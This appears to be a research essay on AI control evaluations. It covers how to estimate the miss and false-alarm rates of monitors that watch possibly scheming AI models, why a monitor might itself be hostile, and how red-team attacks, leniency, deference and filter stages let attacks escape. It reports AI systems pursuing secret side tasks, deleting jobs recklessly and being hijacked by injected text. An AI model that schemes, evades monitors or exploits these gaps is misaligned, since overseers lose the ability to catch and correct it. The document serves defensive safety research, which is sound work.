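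Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue more generally, in *Probing the Improbable*, that a calculated probability of catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. They imagine a report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster if it is, the overall chance is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. They argue that a flaw is more likely to mean the risk is higher than lower, because almost any correction to an estimate that close to zero has to be upward. The same reasoning applies to a very low miss rate.

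A clean record in testing or deployment cannot lower q the way it lowers the estimated failure probability of ordinary software. In an example from Bishop and colleagues, an expert is 99% confident that a program's failure probability is below 0.05%, which only supports a worst-case figure of about 1.05%. After 50 uses without a failure, the worst case falls to 0.057%, because software that usually fails would have been caught by then. But this requires the 50 uses to be representative of real operation and someone to notice every failure. A hostile monitor could behave well during testing, which would make the tests unrepresentative, and in deployment a missed attack looks just like an honest output.

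The developer also has to set q to the probability that the monitor is hostile given that the untrusted model is hostile, because a control evaluation tests what would happen if the untrusted model were trying to cause harm. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its training process produces hostile models, and that if it does, every model from that process is hostile. A monitor from the same process as the untrusted model then has a 10% chance of being hostile, which rises to 100% if the untrusted model is hostile. If the monitor has a separate origin, q might stay near 10% or below, so the monitor's origin can affect the estimate more than its miss rate does.

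A small q matters more for harms that need several successful attacks. If the monitor misses 5% of attacks independently of one another, two attacks both get through 0.25% of the time. A hostile monitor would let both through, so a q of 1% raises the figure to about 1.25%, five times as high. Squaring the 5.95% chance of missing a single attack would understate this as 0.35%. Bishop and colleagues warn against this sort of shortcut because a figure that is conservative for one use of a system may not be conservative for many.

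An independent second check reduces the risk from both the monitor's ordinary misses and the possibility that it is hostile. If the monitor has a miss rate of 0.1% and a 1% chance of being hostile, halving the miss rate lowers the escape probability from 1.1% to 1.05%. A second check that caught half of whatever the monitor let through, whether or not the monitor was hostile, would instead lower it to 0.55%. The developer would have to make sure that whatever might turn the monitor hostile couldn't also disable the second check.

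The formula also implies that a monitor can be worth using even when a developer shouldn't rely on it. Suppose the monitor misses 5% of attacks when it isn't hostile, and does no harm beyond letting attacks through when it is. Using its scores to choose what to review then beats choosing at random unless q, the probability that it is hostile, is above about 99%. A developer who thinks the monitor is 50% likely to be hostile could therefore sensibly run it, while reporting an escape probability of 52.5% instead of 5%.

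Clymer also suggests covering dangers besides scheming, which fits the red team's role well. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* points out that outsiders can take over an AI system that has no hostile aims, for instance by hiding instructions in text it reads. The monitor receives a harmful output whether the model is scheming or has been taken over. A red team that searches for the worst output can therefore stand in for a scheming model, an intruder or a malicious user, as long as it has at least their abilities and information.

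The case for trusting the monitor is harder to extend to intruders, because evidence that a model is too weak to scheme doesn't show that an intruder can't rewrite its prompt or switch it off. The red team can, however, test for an intruder who can only influence what the monitor reads. The developer therefore needs a separate q for each danger. If it thought that an intruder who controlled the untrusted model had a 3% chance of also controlling the monitor, the escape probability for that danger would be 0.97 × 0.05 + 0.03, or 7.85%, even if the monitor itself could never scheme.

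## Which benign failures the measured rates include

Even a harmless monitor misses attacks. It may not understand the code, or it may return a verdict that the surrounding software can't read. Evaluators count misses regardless of cause, so any benign failure raises the measured miss rate if it occurs during the test and the evaluators score it the way the deployed system would treat it.

Whether these conditions hold depends on why the monitor fails. It may lack the skill to recognise an attack, never receive the evidence, or receive the evidence and not use it. It may be lenient towards an agent's account of its own work, or defer to someone else's opinion of that work. Its verdict may vary by chance between runs, and sometimes it returns no usable verdict.

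### Lack of skill

An unskilled monitor makes the same mistakes on test attacks as on real attacks of the same kind, so an ordinary test reveals them. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models as monitors, 12 proprietary and 10 open-source, on 3,010 samples. The samples are paired responses to the same request, and only one in each pair contains misbehaviour, so a monitor can't succeed just by recognising suspicious requests.

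The misbehaviour falls into three categories. Safety and permission violations include insecure code and harmful advice. In the sycophancy and bias category, a hint in the prompt leads a model to give a wrong answer to a question it answered correctly without the hint. Specification gaming means exploiting a loophole to appear successful without doing the task.

Miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and models that missed less tended to raise more false alarms (correlation −0.54). Yang and colleagues give both rates by category for four of the models. Each cell below shows the miss rate, then the false-alarm rate, when the models were prompted for only a yes-or-no verdict.

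| Monitor | Safety and permission violations | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

All four models are more than a year old, so newer ones may do better. The differences between categories are more informative than the absolute miss rates. GPT-4o-mini missed nearly half of the safety violations and DeepSeek-V3 missed 1%, but DeepSeek-V3 missed more of the sycophancy cases. DeepSeek-V3's overall miss rate of 17% depends on this mixture of cases, and a red team that could choose the category would record 33%.

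The false-alarm rates are far above the 1% that the company in the example can handle. If it used Gemini 2.5 Flash with this prompt, the monitor would flag about 3,600 honest outputs a day. A yes-or-no verdict doesn't rank them, so the reviewers would have to pick 100 at random, and an attack would escape detection 97.6% of the time even though the monitor misses only 15% of attacks. Ordinary work would probably set off fewer alarms than these samples, which are counterparts to misbehaviour. Low detection also occurs outside benchmarks. One production judge caught only about one defect in five.

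Training can make a monitor better at detecting one kind of misbehaviour without making it better at detecting others. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, on known misbehaviour that was fairly easy to produce in quantity. Training on safety violations in code cut its miss rate for them from 59% to zero, with a false-alarm rate of 3%, but raised its miss rate for specification gaming in code from 49% to 86%. After training on the full set of 153,581 samples, the miss rate for specification gaming in code was still 70%. Training on sycophancy examples reduced misses in almost every category, but with false-alarm rates of 64% to 93%.

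The results for a larger model, Qwen3-8B, suggest that some of this apparent loss of skill was a change in how readily the model flagged anything. After training on safety violations in code, its miss rate on specification gaming in code rose from 43% to 90%, while its false-alarm rate on the same tasks fell from 47% to 1%. It therefore flagged misbehaving samples more often than other samples by about 10 percentage points before training and 9 points after. The miss rate alone would not have shown that the model could barely tell the two apart either before or after training.

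### Evidence the monitor never receives

A skilled monitor will also miss an attack that leaves no trace in what it reads. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, simulated a customer support desk and inserted single faults into correct runs. Four types of fault left the final reply unchanged. A judge model that read only the customer's request and the final reply still flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type.

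The judge can't have detected these four types of fault, because its input was identical to that from the fault-free run. It flagged runs with these faults and fault-free runs at the same rate. When Mohammadi told the same model to check each step of a run, it flagged every fault of these types and none of 100 fault-free runs.

Mohammadi recommends reporting "paired discrimination", the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on the clean runs they came from. This is zero for the judge that was given only the reply. In a control evaluation, the review budget gives some protection against the same mistake. If the threshold is set to flag 1% of honest outputs, a monitor that can't distinguish attacks from honest outputs will also flag only 1% of attacks, so its measured miss rate will be 99%.

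Suppose five of the red team's 200 attacks left no trace in the monitor's input. The monitor would almost certainly miss all five, which would be half of its ten misses. As-is measurement counts these misses correctly if the monitor receives the same information in the test as it will in use. The company could prevent them by showing the current monitor more of the record, but not by buying a more capable one.

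Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, uses a mathematical bound to show how much missing evidence limits any monitor. It concerns balanced accuracy, the average of the share of attacks flagged and the share of honest outputs passed. Guessing gives 50%. For any monitor that reads the record of one session, however capable it is,

*balanced accuracy* ≤ ½ + ½TV

Total variation distance (TV) measures how much two probability distributions differ. Here, they are the distributions of the records the monitor reads when the output is honest and when it is an attack. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of records. It is 0 if attacks and honest outputs produce the same records with the same frequencies, and 1 if no record could come from both.

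Suppose the monitor receives only a one-word summary of each output. The summary is "unusual" for 60% of attacks and 30% of honest outputs, and "routine" for the rest. TV is then 0.3, and no monitor can do better than 65%. Flagging every output marked "unusual" achieves this, because it catches 60% of attacks and passes 70% of honest outputs.

The proof is short. Balanced accuracy equals one half plus half the difference between the flag rates on attacks and on honest outputs, and that difference can't exceed TV. The same inequality can be written in terms of the two error rates:

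*miss rate* + *false-alarm rate* ≥ 1 − TV

With the one-word summary, the monitor would have to miss at least 69% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. The monitor in the running example misses 5% at that rate so, ignoring sampling error, TV for its input must be at least 0.94. Most of the red team's attacks must therefore have left some evidence in the monitor's input.

### Evidence the monitor receives but does not use

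Monitors often fall short of this bound. Xu divides a monitor's distance from perfect accuracy into three parts. Write K for the largest difference in flag rates that a monitor could achieve with the background knowledge it has. K can't exceed TV. Then

1 − *balanced accuracy* = ½(1 − TV) + ½(TV − K) + (½ + ½K − *balanced accuracy*)

The first term is irreducible error, which no monitor could avoid with this input. The second is error from missing knowledge, where the input contains the evidence but the monitor lacks the facts needed to interpret it. The third, which Xu calls utilisation, is error from failing to use evidence that the monitor has the knowledge to interpret.

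Xu measured these parts with tasks in which an assistant serving many customers tells one of them a personal detail, such as a delivery address. The monitor must decide whether the detail came from another customer's data. In one version, the right and wrong values are equally plausible and a coin toss decides which is which, so TV is 0. Nine AI models scored about 50%, which is the best possible result.

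In another version, the leaked value is the wrong kind for the field, such as a blood group given as a delivery address. TV is 1, and a 20-line program that checks whether the value belongs in the field scores 100%. The nine models averaged 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Xu attributes the whole 39.1-point shortfall to utilisation, because a model doesn't need special knowledge to see that a blood group isn't an address.

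A control version of the test measures how the models score when they lack the necessary knowledge. The leaked value is of the right kind, but it is always one that the test's software designated in advance. TV is again 1, because anyone who knew the designated values could score 100%. The models had no way to know them and averaged 49.8%.

Xu then added a sentence to the prompt telling the monitor to check whether the value was the right kind for the field. Across the seven models tested both ways, the average rose from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap to a perfect score. Where TV was 0, the same sentence made no useful difference (50.3% before and 49.2% after), as the bound requires. Most of the gap therefore came from models not applying a check they could carry out. Xu doesn't explain the remaining 16.2 points, which could reflect a lack of ability.

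Changing the prompt doesn't always help a monitor use the evidence. Yang and colleagues also tried a prompt that required monitors to quote evidence for any misbehaviour they reported. With this prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash's miss rate fell from 15% to 7%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 36% to 58%, so it became worse at telling misbehaviour from benign behaviour. Qwen3-14B improved on both measures.

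When a monitor is tested as is, its measured miss rate includes attacks it missed because it didn't use evidence it had, as long as its prompt is the same in the test and in deployment. If evaluators told the monitor which attacks to look for, but the deployed prompt didn't, they would report too low a miss rate.

Session length also affects how well some monitors perform. Xu gave seven monitors two runs to compare and an explicit rule for comparing them, then varied the sessions from 2 to 64 turns. Five of the monitors held steady or improved. The other two were nearly perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and barely beat chance on long ones. Their short-session scores did not predict this drop, so a company whose coding agents work for hours would learn little from testing either monitor on short extracts.

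*The Oversight Gap* is a single-author preprint that tests only nine models, including older ones such as GPT-4o, mostly on artificial tasks. Xu reports that an earlier version of the benchmark contained an accidental pattern that invalidated three findings, even though two AI judges had certified that version as sound. The bound is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on these experiments, but the percentages come from them, and there is little reason to expect the same percentages from a monitor that reads software changes.

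### Leniency and deference

A monitor may understand the evidence and still judge the agent that produced it too leniently. Earlier research found that language models tend to prefer their own outputs to other models' outputs. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether a model rates the same action more favourably when the conversation makes the action look like its own. All ten models they tested showed this effect, though not in every task.

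In one experiment, GPT-5 rated software patches it had written. Its ratings separated working patches from broken ones with a score of 0.99 when it saw the patches in a fresh conversation (guessing would give 0.5). The score fell to 0.92 when it rated them later in the conversation where it had written them, and to 0.89 when it rated them in the same answer. Its ratings rose more for broken patches than for working ones. In another task, this bias made a monitor five times as likely to approve an insecure patch.

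Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect on the bias. The bias came mainly from the patch's position in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had written the patch itself. Claude Sonnet 4 still scored 0.99 when it rated GPT-5's patches in a format that made them look like its own. A developer who tested a self-reviewing agent on a fixed set of patches from another model could therefore measure a score of 0.99 for an agent that would score closer to 0.9 on its own patches in deployment.

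Because the effect is larger for bad work, a harmless monitor's errors can happen to favour an attacker. Khullar and colleagues compare the result to collusion, although they think it unlikely to have the same cause. The bias still depends on the monitor's input, so evaluators can reproduce it by having the monitor judge outputs that come from the same source, and appear in the same place in the conversation, as they would in deployment. A separate monitor that reads each output in a fresh conversation mostly avoids this bias, though it may still be swayed by a reassuring note.

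Monitors can also defer to a third party. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied judges that could check an agent's work with tools, for instance by running code or querying a database. Each judge assessed a piece of work three times, and the researchers took the majority verdict. They then repeated the test with a false note, attributed to an expert, that gave the opposite verdict. Across four judge models and five datasets, the note overturned up to 40% of verdicts that had been correct. Chance may explain a few of these reversals, since a majority of three can change on a rerun even without the note.

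Brown and colleagues used a panel of three AI models to classify the reversals. For the two Claude judges, the panel attributed between 67% and 75% of them to over-trust, meaning the judge investigated, reached the right conclusion and then abandoned it to agree with the note. Smaller judges more often stopped investigating early or invented evidence.

When a line in the prompt told the judge not to rely on earlier reviews, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reversed 5% of its correct verdicts, down from 18%. But the line also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected, from 30% to 12%.

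When a company filters flagged cases in stages, a second monitor that reads the first one's verdict may repeat its mistakes, so the second check isn't independent. Evaluators would miss this if they tested the second monitor on outputs without the first one's verdict. On four of the five datasets, false notes that claimed failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes that claimed success. If a monitor behaved similarly, deference would raise its false-alarm rate more than its miss rate. Evaluators therefore need to include such notes with honest outputs as well as with attacks.

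### Chance

Several studies have given AI judges the same material repeatedly. Yorke's *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) used pinned or logged versions of the judge, and Ayyagari and *The Coin Flip Judge* provide further figures. The studies measure change differently, so the figures in the last column can't be ranked against each other.

| Study | What the judge decided | Repeats | How often verdicts changed |
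|---|---|---|---|
| Yorke | which of two answers was better, or a tie | 3 runs of 500 prompts | 21.2% of prompts between two runs, on average |
| Ayyagari | which of two answers was better | 10 runs of 50 prompts | 20% of prompts at least once |
| *The Coin Flip Judge* | which of two answers was better | 50 trials of 29 tasks | 13.6% of trials differed from the task's usual verdict |
| *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* | whether an answer met a criterion | 5 passes | 2.9% of cases at least once |

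The last of these tasks is the most similar to flagging an output, and it has the lowest figure. But another judge in the same paper assessed 82 cases twice and gave the same verdict both times in only 71.

Reruns mostly change outcomes in close cases. In Yorke's study, a rerun changed 43.4% of outcomes where a separate run had rated the two answers equal, but only about 5% where that separate run had strongly preferred one. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, every case that changed had an average probability within 0.1 of 0.5. A monitor's verdicts should likewise vary most for outputs that score near the threshold.

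These changes can mostly cancel out. Yorke found that an unchanged rerun moved the overall score by only about one point out of 100. Of the 105 outcomes that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved in favour of one model and 49 in favour of the other. A monitor's miss rate can similarly stay near 5% while the attacks it misses differ from run to run. As-is measurement includes these chance misses, but separating them from systematic ones requires more than one run.

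Running the monitor a second time on the same attacks can show whether its misses are random or consistent. If m(x) is the probability that the monitor misses attack x, two independent runs disagree about x with probability 2 × m(x) × (1 − m(x)). If the monitor misses each of 200 attacks with probability 5%, two runs will disagree about 19 of them (9.5%) on average. If it always misses the same ten attacks and always catches the rest, the two runs won't disagree at all.

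Suppose the evaluators run the 200 attacks twice. The monitor misses ten each time, but only six are the same, so the runs disagree on eight attacks, or 4%. If every attack were equally likely to be missed, the runs would disagree on 9.5% of attacks on average. Dividing 4% by 9.5% suggests that chance accounts for about 42% of the variation in the monitor's verdicts and consistent differences between attacks account for the rest. This estimate is rough because there are so few misses. More runs would improve it and show which attacks the monitor misses every time.

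The distinction affects whether the company should run the monitor several times and take a majority vote. If the monitor misses a certain attack 30% of the time, the majority of three runs misses it 21.6% of the time, and the majority of eleven 7.8%. If the monitor misses the attack 70% of the time, a majority vote misses it more often than a single run does, and if it always misses the attack, voting changes nothing. *The Coin Flip Judge* found that eleven trials were enough, on average, for a majority to match the verdict from 50 trials with 95% probability, though that verdict could still be wrong.

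*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (Mehta, 2026) shows that voting does little to correct systematic error. Mehta ran four AI agents ten times each on 200 questions. Taking the majority answer from three runs raised accuracy by at most two percentage points. Depending on the agent, 5.5% to 10% of the questions drew a consistent approach but a wrong answer. These agents were answering questions, not monitoring, but repetition has the same limit for monitors. Detecting a consistent error requires knowing the right answer, and in a control evaluation the red team knows which outputs are attacks.

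Whether an error counts as random also depends on what the evaluators hold constant. *The Coin Flip Judge* shuffled the order of the two answers between trials, and one of its judges significantly favoured whichever came first. Some of the 13.6% may therefore be a systematic preference that looks random because the order was random. Conversely, an error caused by a misleading note will look systematic if every run includes that note, even though the error would disappear without it.

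Evaluators can measure the effect of a condition by changing it, finding the share of outcomes that differ, and subtracting the share that differ between identical runs. When Yorke told the judge to put accuracy first, 26.9% of outcomes differed from those under the original instructions. Rerunning each version unchanged altered about 20% of outcomes on average, so the new instructions accounted for only 6.7 percentage points.

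Evaluators who use repeated runs still need to report the miss rate of the monitor as deployed. If that monitor runs once per output, they should average the single-run results. Scoring each attack by the majority of eleven runs would give the miss rate of a monitor the company isn't using.

### Unreadable verdicts

A monitor can also fail by returning no usable verdict, perhaps because it runs out of time or answers in the wrong format. This was rare in Yorke's experiment, where software could read 16,996 of 17,000 verdicts, and Yorke left the incomplete cases out of the comparisons. If software could read fewer than half the verdicts in a test condition, Xu recorded the condition as a failure instead of scoring it. This happened once, and Xu reran the condition.

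A control evaluation measures what the whole system does, so it has to count unreadable verdicts according to how the deployed system handles those outputs. Leaving them out makes sense in research on how well a model judges. If a monitor flags 186 of 200 attacks, misses 10 and returns an unreadable verdict on 4, dropping those four gives a miss rate of 10/196, or 5.1%. If the deployed system lets such outputs pass, the actual miss rate is 14/200, or 7%.

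The system could instead send outputs with unreadable verdicts to the reviewers, which would keep the miss rate at 5%. But if 2% of verdicts on honest outputs were also unreadable, that would add 200 cases a day to a queue with room for 100. Alternatively, the system could run the monitor again, in which case the evaluators should do the same in the test, with the same retry limit.

### What the rule captures

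| Cause of failure | Does as-is measurement include it? | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Lack of skill | yes | the test includes the kinds of attack that the monitor can't recognise |
| Evidence absent from the input | yes | the monitor receives the same information as in use |
| Evidence present but unused | yes | the prompt and the length of sessions match those in use |
| Leniency and deference | only if the test reproduces what causes them | the monitor reads the same explanations and earlier verdicts, in the same place in the conversation |
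| Chance | yes, as an average | the settings, server load and number of runs per verdict match those in use |
| Technical failure | only if the evaluators count it | they treat unreadable verdicts as the deployed system does |

The rule can therefore account for a monitor that is unreliable but not hostile. Evaluators can in principle measure all of these failures without assuming that the monitor is working against them. Lack of skill, missing evidence and chance are the easiest to include, because running the deployed monitor on a varied set of attacks usually reveals them. Evaluators are more likely to leave out leniency and deference, because tidy test cases often lack the surrounding conversation and the notes from other reviewers. They can also lose technical failures while cleaning their data. Leaving out any of these failures usually makes the measured miss rate too low, even though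 every verdict it counts is recorded accurately.

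## When error rates from the test hold in use

The company in the running example measured a 5% miss rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and it wants to rely on both next month. Each rate is an average of the monitor's responses over a mix of inputs. Apart from sampling error, both rates will hold if the monitor's response function, the mix of attacks and the mix of honest outputs are all the same as in the test.

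This condition is stricter than necessary. The mix can change without affecting either rate if the monitor flags the new outputs as often as the ones they replaced. As long as the response function stays the same, neither rate can change by more than the total variation distance between the old mix and the new one. This bound is weak when the rates are small. If 2% of honest outputs changed from ones the monitor always passes to ones it always flags, the distance would be only 0.02, but a false-alarm rate of 1% would rise to 3%.

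A safety estimate requires only an upper bound on the miss rate in use, and the measured 5% is one if real attacks are no harder to catch than the red team's. But the miss rate is harder to check than the false-alarm rate. Because attacks are rare or absent, a developer can get a good idea of the false-alarm rate by counting flags every day, whereas it has no daily count of misses.

Updates and server load can change how the monitor responds to a given input. Even if the monitor stays the same, the mix of inputs can change without anyone intending harm.

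### The spectrum effect

In a 1978 paper in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the physicians David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein asked why many diagnostic tests had looked excellent when they were new and then disappointed in practice. One reason was that researchers had tried the tests on too narrow a range, or spectrum, of people. A study that compares severely ill patients with healthy volunteers makes a test look better than it is, because doctors mostly use it on people who have early or mild disease, or a different illness with similar symptoms. One of the two tests they examined was the blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen, a substance linked to bowel cancer.

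Suppose a blood test detects 95% of advanced tumours and 50% of early ones. In a study of 90 patients with advanced tumours and 10 with early ones, it will detect 90.5% of the tumours on average. In a clinic where only 20 of every 100 tumours are advanced and the rest are early, the same test will detect 59%.

Blatant attacks lower the measured miss rate in a control evaluation because they are easy to catch, as advanced tumours do in a trial of a cancer test. Suppose a red team makes 160 blatant attacks, of which the monitor misses 2, and 40 subtle attacks, of which it misses 8. The overall miss rate is 5%, but a hostile model that made only subtle attacks would escape detection 20% of the time. Evaluators can report this higher rate only if the red team has produced some subtle attacks. If all the attacks had been blatant, they would have measured a miss rate of about 1% and had no data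 on the more dangerous subtle ones.

Companies mostly test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts written to contain the kind of harmful action a misaligned model might take. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the company's Claude Mythos Preview model, gives some reasons to suspect that such transcripts are too easy to detect. Anthropic made some of its transcripts by having a model that complies with any request play a misaligned character, and that model may reveal itself more readily than a model that was actually misaligned. Others come from SHADE-Arena, a set of tasks in which a model pursues a secret side task while doing ordinary work. Anthropic thinks the model may be more likely to reveal the side task because it comes from the prompt rather than from training.

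The monitor did not seem to depend on such slips. When the evaluators removed direct discussion of the side goal from the model's written reasoning, a monitor reading only that reasoning still flagged 97% of the conversations. The same monitor caught all three deliberately misaligned models that Anthropic tried, but Anthropic had trained those models to undermine the company without training them to hide it. They resemble Ransohoff and Feinstein's severely ill patients, whose disease is easier to detect than a mild case.

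Anthropic also published results for a monitor that reads the prompt as well as the model's response. An earlier version gave its verdict immediately, and a later one writes out its reasoning first.

| What the monitor read | Flagged by the earlier version | Flagged by the later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| Transcripts that people made in an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
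| Test runs in which the model completed a secret side task | 70% | 93% |
| Real internal transcripts with reckless behaviour or security risks | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Ordinary internal traffic | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version did better on all three sets of constructed attacks but worse, by one transcript, on the real cases. Seven transcripts are too few to establish that real cases are harder, and these seven record recklessness during ordinary work, not attacks by a hostile model. Still, the gap between 100% and 5 of 7 is in the direction the spectrum effect predicts.

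Even the seven may make the monitor look better than it is, because somebody had to notice them. Ransohoff and Feinstein also warned about studies in which the test result affects how doctors establish the true diagnosis. If doctors take a tissue sample only from patients who test positive, they will rarely discover the tumours that the test missed. Companies have a similar problem with real incidents. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), notes OpenAI's report that its monitor flags every transcript that employees had independently flagged. GovAI objects that this reveals little if employees catch only the obvious cases.

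The honest sample can be unrepresentative in the same way as the healthy volunteers. An honest agent sometimes deletes files in bulk, changes permissions or tests a system for security holes, and these actions look much more like attacks than correcting a spelling mistake does. If the company took its 1,000 honest outputs mainly from routine fixes, a threshold set at their tenth-highest score would be too low, and the monitor would flag more than 1% of the real workload.

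### Making test attacks harder than real ones

Red teams can address the worry about easy attacks by making theirs harder to catch than anything a real model is likely to attempt. CeSIA's argument for treating the measured miss rate as an upper bound would then hold.

Anthropic's results suggest that red teams can find attacks a monitor misses. A staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the company's monitoring and found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught. In a separate test of the monitoring it uses during training, Anthropic had a model rewrite transcripts to make them less noticeable. Anthropic considered the most demanding version of that test unrealistically adversarial.

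However, a low detection rate doesn't prove that the test attacks are good. The monitor that reads only the model's response flagged just 72% of one synthetic set. According to Anthropic, in some of the misses the model considered a misaligned action in its reasoning and then rejected it. Anthropic would have liked the monitor to flag those too, but a model that decides against an attack has not carried one out undetected. Evaluators should first check that each test attack would have caused the harm in question. The table's third row meets that standard, since it covers only the 69 runs in which the model achieved its secret objective.

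Real incidents provide the most direct comparison. If test attacks are harder than real ones, the monitor should flag a smaller share of test attacks than of real incidents discovered by other means, such as damage or network logs. On Anthropic's seven real transcripts, the monitor instead flagged a smaller share of the real incidents. A company could improve on this comparison by keeping every such incident and running each new version of the monitor on the collection, though the collection would still exclude any incidents that nobody noticed.

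Evaluators can also track how the miss rate changes as the red team works longer. Suppose the company's red team records a miss rate of 5% after one week, 8% after two and still 8% after four. Extra effort has stopped producing attacks that are harder to catch, at least with that team's methods, so a real model would need a new idea to do better. If the figures were 5%, 10% and 20%, the company would have no reason to expect the next month's attacks to be any easier to catch. The METR exercise resembles the second pattern, because the monitor did far worse against the best strategy than against the average one.

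Finally, experienced reviewers could try to tell test attacks from genuine transcripts when the harmful step is hidden. If they succeed, the test attacks have some telltale format that the monitor could also be picking up. If they fail, a telltale format is less likely, but the harmful step itself could still be unrealistically blatant. All of this evidence is indirect, because nobody has a representative sample of attacks by hostile models to compare with.

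### A new model under the same monitor

Companies replace their untrusted models every few months, and each replacement changes the honest distribution. Suppose 95% of the outputs in the running example are ordinary edits and 5% are changes to infrastructure such as servers and permissions. The monitor flags 0.5% of the ordinary edits and 10.5% of the infrastructure changes. The company then switches to a more capable model, and its staff give it more of the infrastructure work.

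| Honest outputs | Old model, per day | Flags | New model, per day | Flags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary edits | 9,500 | 47.5 | 7,500 | 37.5 |
| Infrastructure changes | 500 | 52.5 | 2,500 | 262.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 300 |

The false-alarm rate has risen from 1% to 3% because the mix of outputs has changed, though the monitor responds to each kind of output exactly as before. The reviewers can still read only 100 flagged outputs a day, so they leave another 200 unread each day.

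The company could have predicted the 3% if it had measured the false-alarm rate separately for each kind of work and known how the workload would change. That method fails if the new model also writes ordinary edits differently, for instance by making longer changes that touch more files. The company would then need a new honest sample, which it could collect before the switch by running the new model on recorded tasks.

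With the new sample, the company can raise the threshold until the monitor again flags 1% of honest outputs. The 5% miss rate doesn't apply at the higher threshold. If the evaluators kept the scores of the 200 attacks, they can find the new miss rate by counting how many fall below the new threshold. But the red team produced those attacks using the old model's abilities. The new model may be capable of attacks that the old one couldn't carry out, so the red team has to produce a new set.

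In Anthropic's table, the share of ordinary traffic that the monitor flagged rose from 0.3% to 1%. The monitor changed as well as the traffic, so this may not be a real example of the same effect. To separate the causes, Anthropic could run the earlier monitor on the later traffic. If it still flagged 0.3%, the whole increase would come from the new monitor.

Monitors don't stay in service long either. In April, Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 for both of its offline monitors. By the time of *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, it had switched the monitor that reads prompts to Opus 4.8. The detection rates in the table are therefore for a monitor that Anthropic no longer uses.

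Carlucci and colleagues, whose team includes researchers from the University of Oxford and the AI risk organisation SaferAI, describe a "model swap discontinuity", in which a company upgrades its coding agent and the agent's behaviour changes overnight, while the monitor is still calibrated to the old agent. They think this could happen if staff get access to a new model before the company has finished testing it or prepared new monitors. Their analysis of a generic AI company used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, a safety engineering technique in which an analyst lists an organisation's activities, traces how the output of each affects the others, and asks whether ordinary variation could combine into an accident without any single part failing.

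They also describe a slower process in which, over weeks and months, staff grant exceptions to permissions, leave review requirements unchanged as the volume of code grows, and remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything. Each decision seems reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and all loosen control. Removing unused rules is especially risky when attacks are rare, because even a rule that would catch nine attacks in ten will have caught nothing if nobody has attacked. An evaluation done before these changes would overstate the current strength of the safeguards.

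In a third pattern, the agent gradually changes what counts as normal. The agent writes code, the company merges it, and the agent reads it as context for the next task. After some months, the agent has written some of the tests and documentation that help people and monitors recognise unusual changes. A monitor that compares each change with the surrounding code could then rate a certain attack as less unusual than it did in the control evaluation, even though it would still respond the same way to the same change in the same surroundings.

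Carlucci and colleagues describe how companies say they operate, and have not confirmed that any of these patterns occurs in practice. They also used a language model to suggest candidate patterns. The gap after a model swap hardly needs confirmation, since it follows arithmetically from the changed mix of work, but only a company's own records could show how large the gap is or how long it lasts. Carlucci and colleagues propose that a company detect when a model has outgrown its controls and then either upgrade the controls or restrict the model to what the controls can cover. The company in the example could keep its new model on the old mix of work until it had measured both error rates again.

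### From the monitor to the whole pipeline

A miss rate can hold perfectly in use and still be the wrong figure to rely on, because the monitor is only one stage in a pipeline. For an attack to end in a catch, the monitor has to read it and flag it, any later filters have to pass it on, and a reviewer has to recognise it. Therefore

*escape probability* = 1 − c × d × s × v

where c is the chance that the monitor reads the attack, d the share of those attacks that it flags, s the share of flagged attacks that reach a reviewer, and v the share of those that the reviewer recognises. If the monitor reads everything and no filter follows it, c and s are 1 and this reduces to the earlier formula.

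Anthropic tested one of its filters by inserting five red-team transcripts into a day's real traffic, and the filter kept four of them. If the company in the example added a filter that kept 80% of flagged attacks, its escape probability would rise from 5% to 24% (1 − 0.95 × 0.8), even with perfect reviewers. Five transcripts are far too few to establish the 80% rate, but they are enough to show that the monitor's error rate can't be used as the pipeline's.

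In two real incidents, Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of computing jobs. The monitor flagged both, but the later stage of the pipeline surfaced neither, probably because that stage concentrates on behaviour that could lead to the most serious harms.

Evaluators also can't safely multiply the monitor's and filter's separately measured rates. The filter only receives attacks that the monitor has flagged. These may be mostly blatant ones that the filter also tends to keep, in which case multiplying would overstate the chance of escape. If the filter tends to discard the kinds of attack that the monitor is good at catching, multiplying would understate that chance. Evaluators can avoid the problem by inserting attacks at the start and counting how many reach a reviewer. Anthropic had not done this with adversarially generated transcripts, and it regularly changed the filters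 without measuring how the changes affected detection.

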